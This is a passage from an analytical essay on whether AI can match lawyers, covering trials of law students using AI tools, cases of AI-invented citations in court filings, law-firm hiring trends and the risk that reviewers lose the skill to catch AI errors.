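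The next trial produced better results with newer tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, first circulated in 2025, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 students at two American law schools six realistic assignments, such as writing a client email, drafting a legal memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. The researchers randomised which tool each student used for each task. LawNext (2025) reported the results from the paper's first version.

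| Result | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on four of the six tasks | 10 to 28% | 8 to 15% |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | 12 to 28% | 14 to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the work submitted | 11 | 3 |

In the published version, productivity rose by 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six tasks. The students' work became clearer and better organised, and o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. The evidence that AI made the work more accurate was mixed, and neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract the students had to draft. Two law firms helped fund the study, while OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI provided only free access.

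*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published in Insurance Thought Leadership by one of the researchers, argues that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That is the right question for a firm deciding whether to buy the software. But the trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether the students improved on what the AI would have produced without them. If they did not, the same results would support replacing them with AI.

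Worledge and colleagues included that third condition in July 2026. They built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks debt cases against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They used the assistant for half of the reviews.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
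| Last payment proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Judgment requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the differences could be due to chance. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. On these figures, adding a student to the AI removed about seven errors per hundred cases. The students spent a little over four minutes on each case, so removing one error took roughly an hour. That hour is more likely to be worthwhile if it stops a company from seizing the wages of someone who owes nothing than if it corrects an address. GPT-4.1 was already an old model by then, and a stronger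 one would leave students fewer errors to find.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a larger experiment outside law, with a more discouraging result for human reviewers. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks with one of 13 models or with none, and experts graded the work out of seven. On self-contained tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5. The models' own answers improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. Yet people using the models averaged about 4.3 whether their model was weak or strong. They improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse, even though a grade of five or more would have doubled their pay.

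The averages behind the flat line at 4.3 are noisy, so stronger models may have helped somewhat. Noise is less likely to explain the gap between 4.3 and 6. But the participants were not specialists, and the tasks took less than an hour. A tax partner who sees that a model has misunderstood a client's business can contribute more than someone editing a memo that is already better than they could write. The two experiments suggest that even a qualified reviewer improves AI's work only while they know or notice something it has missed.

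### Invented citations and the people who should have caught them

False citations are the best-documented failure of checking. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in the year to April 2026, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026). Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech’s Fault?* reports that most entries involve people representing themselves, but that nearly 600 involved lawyers by 2 June, and more than 460 of those had led to professional sanctions. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

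These counts do not show how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with it. The growth rate is also misleading, since Charlotin began compiling the database only in April 2025. Cases could increase even if models made fewer mistakes, as long as many more people used them.

The two best-known cases of 2026 are more informative about the lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell's staff did not follow the firm's AI policies and training, and a second review missed the errors in its filing to a New York bankruptcy court. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that lawyers from an opposing firm found the errors and the list of corrections ran to three pages.

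At Pinsent Masons, the AI tool that supplied the non-existent insolvency rule had repeatedly warned the junior to check its answers against authoritative sources. When the judge, Mark Mullen, queried the rule, the firm sent a second letter saying that the wording summarised several rules. The judge found that explanation "impossible to accept", and it emerged that AI had helped to write that letter too. Legal Cheek's *Pinsent Masons slammed by judge over junior lawyer's AI blunder* (2026) adds that the supervisors had not known AI was being used. *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* (So, 2026) reports that the judge criticised a partner and a solicitor by name for not checking the junior's work.

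Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Mondaq that a lot of this is "just bad lawyering". That is fair, because looking up a rule takes a minute, and it makes the cases poor evidence that AI will never outpace lawyers. Software can confirm that a rule or case exists, so this kind of error should be among the first to disappear. The cases are stronger evidence against the claim that AI is safe because a lawyer reviews its work. If reviewers at leading firms miss a rule that doesn't exist, they will probably also miss a real case that doesn't support the argument, which is harder to spot.

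### What hiring reveals

The 100 largest US law firms reduced their hiring of new graduates from 5,917 to 4,613 in 2025, a fall of 22 per cent. Someone who believes AI already matches junior associates could take this as confirmation. But Derek Muller, the Notre Dame professor who complained about the moving window in Amodei's prediction, argues that the industry would not recruit as it does now if it expected AI to replace these recruits. TaxProf Blog quotes him as saying that firms are offering five-figure signing bonuses to first-year law students and competing over stipends for public interest work.

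Both could be right about the facts, since firms may want fewer recruits and compete harder for the best ones. But we can learn little from either fact about how good AI is. The formula for lawyers' hours gives a 22 per cent fall if AI takes over 22 per cent of juniors' work and demand stays the same, but also if AI does nothing and firms expect 22 per cent less work.

Firms' early recruiting makes the fall even harder to attribute to AI. Muller says firms are paying for people who will arrive in 30 months. If they recruited the graduates of 2025 that early, they chose many of them in the first months of 2023, around the release of GPT-4 and during a slump in corporate deals. That hiring could hardly reflect the abilities of models released two years later.

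Muller's evidence is more useful because it is about the future. Firms are spending their own money because they expect to want these people in two or three years. However, the firms are experts in law, not in forecasting AI, and a signing bonus is cheap compared with being short of staff. A firm that bills by the hour may also keep juniors whose work AI could do better, because clients still pay for the juniors' time. It also needs some recruits to become partners in ten years, whatever AI can do by then.

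Announcements of job cuts, by contrast, may overstate AI's role. Axios reports that Clifford Chance, one of the largest international firms, cited AI when it cut jobs in 2025. AI may well have been the reason, but it is also a more attractive explanation to give clients than a shortage of work. Hiring can show what firms expect to need, but finding out whether AI does the work better requires comparing its work with that of lawyers.

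### Who will be able to judge the AI

If firms do hire fewer juniors, or give them less routine work, the effect on lawyers' skill may matter more than the effect on jobs. Axios warns of lawyers who supervise AI without ever having developed the judgement to know when it is wrong. In the formula for checking, *d* would fall. Suppose 2 per cent of an AI's documents contain a serious error. If a reviewer catches 60 per cent of those errors, 0.8 per cent of documents still contain one after review. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent, the figure is 1.4 per cent. Clients would get worse service, and AI's lead over lawyers working alone would widen, without any change in the AI.

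Medicine offers some direct evidence that professionals can lose skills in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun to use AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. In Go, by contrast, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional players made better decisions after AI surpassed them. Go players can study an AI's moves and soon discover whether a new idea wins, whereas a lawyer may wait years to learn whether a clause worked.

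The only trial on this question in law lasted a few hours and had an encouraging result. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how four professors gave about 100 students five sources on an unfamiliar legal topic. Those who summarised the sources with AI did between 50 and 70 per cent better than the rest. All the students then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better, although the professors had expected them to do worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, though, the students could consult their earlier memos, so the AI group may have reasoned better only because it had better notes. The AI group showed no loss of understanding on a closed-book quiz.

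In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their work with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. This suggests that good lawyers have the most to lose from careless use of AI. The professors also warn that skills may still decay over years of use, which a trial lasting one afternoon cannot test.

Firms could train juniors in other ways. In a study by Salinas and colleagues, professors preferred AI's explanations to those of fellow professors, so AI might be a good tutor. It could also invent practice files with hidden problems and mark the answers immediately, giving a junior more varied practice than a busy partner can. The obstacle is money, because clients used to fund much of a junior's training by paying for the memos. If AI writes the memo, the firm has to pay a junior to write a second one that nobody needs, and the junior may then take the skill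 to a competitor. Each firm would do better if its rivals did the training, so a regulator might have to require it.

A shortage of experienced lawyers would eventually slow AI's progress in law as well, because developers rely on them to write rubrics and to judge which of two answers is better. Clients already choose lawyers largely by reputation and by what other lawyers think of them. If few lawyers could tell an excellent legal opinion from a merely plausible one, clients would have no good way to find out whether AI had surpassed the best lawyers.
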